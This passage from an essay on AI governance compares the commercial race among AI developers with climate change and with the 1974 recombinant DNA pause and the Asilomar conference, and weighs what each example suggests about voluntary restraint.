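Climate change is a better comparison than nuclear power for the commercial side of the AI problem. Whoever burns fossil fuel keeps the benefit and shares the harm with everyone. A country that will suffer 1 per cent of the world's climate damage has a selfish reason to cut its emissions only where the cut costs less than a hundredth of the damage it prevents. Governments have agreed since 1992 that the danger is real, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. This is evidence against expecting agreement about a shared danger to produce restraint by itself. But the harm from emissions builds up slowly, scientists can measure it, and no single emitter can cause a catastrophe alone. A leading AI developer might be able to cause one, which gives it a stronger selfish reason for care than any one emitter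 has. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than emitters, so an agreement would need fewer signatures, though one defector could do much more damage.

The biologists who suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 are a more hopeful example, because they were rivals and stopped before anyone was hurt. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. No one is known to have broken the pause. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Like AI developers, they disagreed about a danger that nobody had observed. But they had to wait only about seven months, they had practical ways to contain their experiments,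 and many depended on government grants that came with safety conditions from 1976. They also had little money at stake during the pause. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of the technique, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until a year after the conference.
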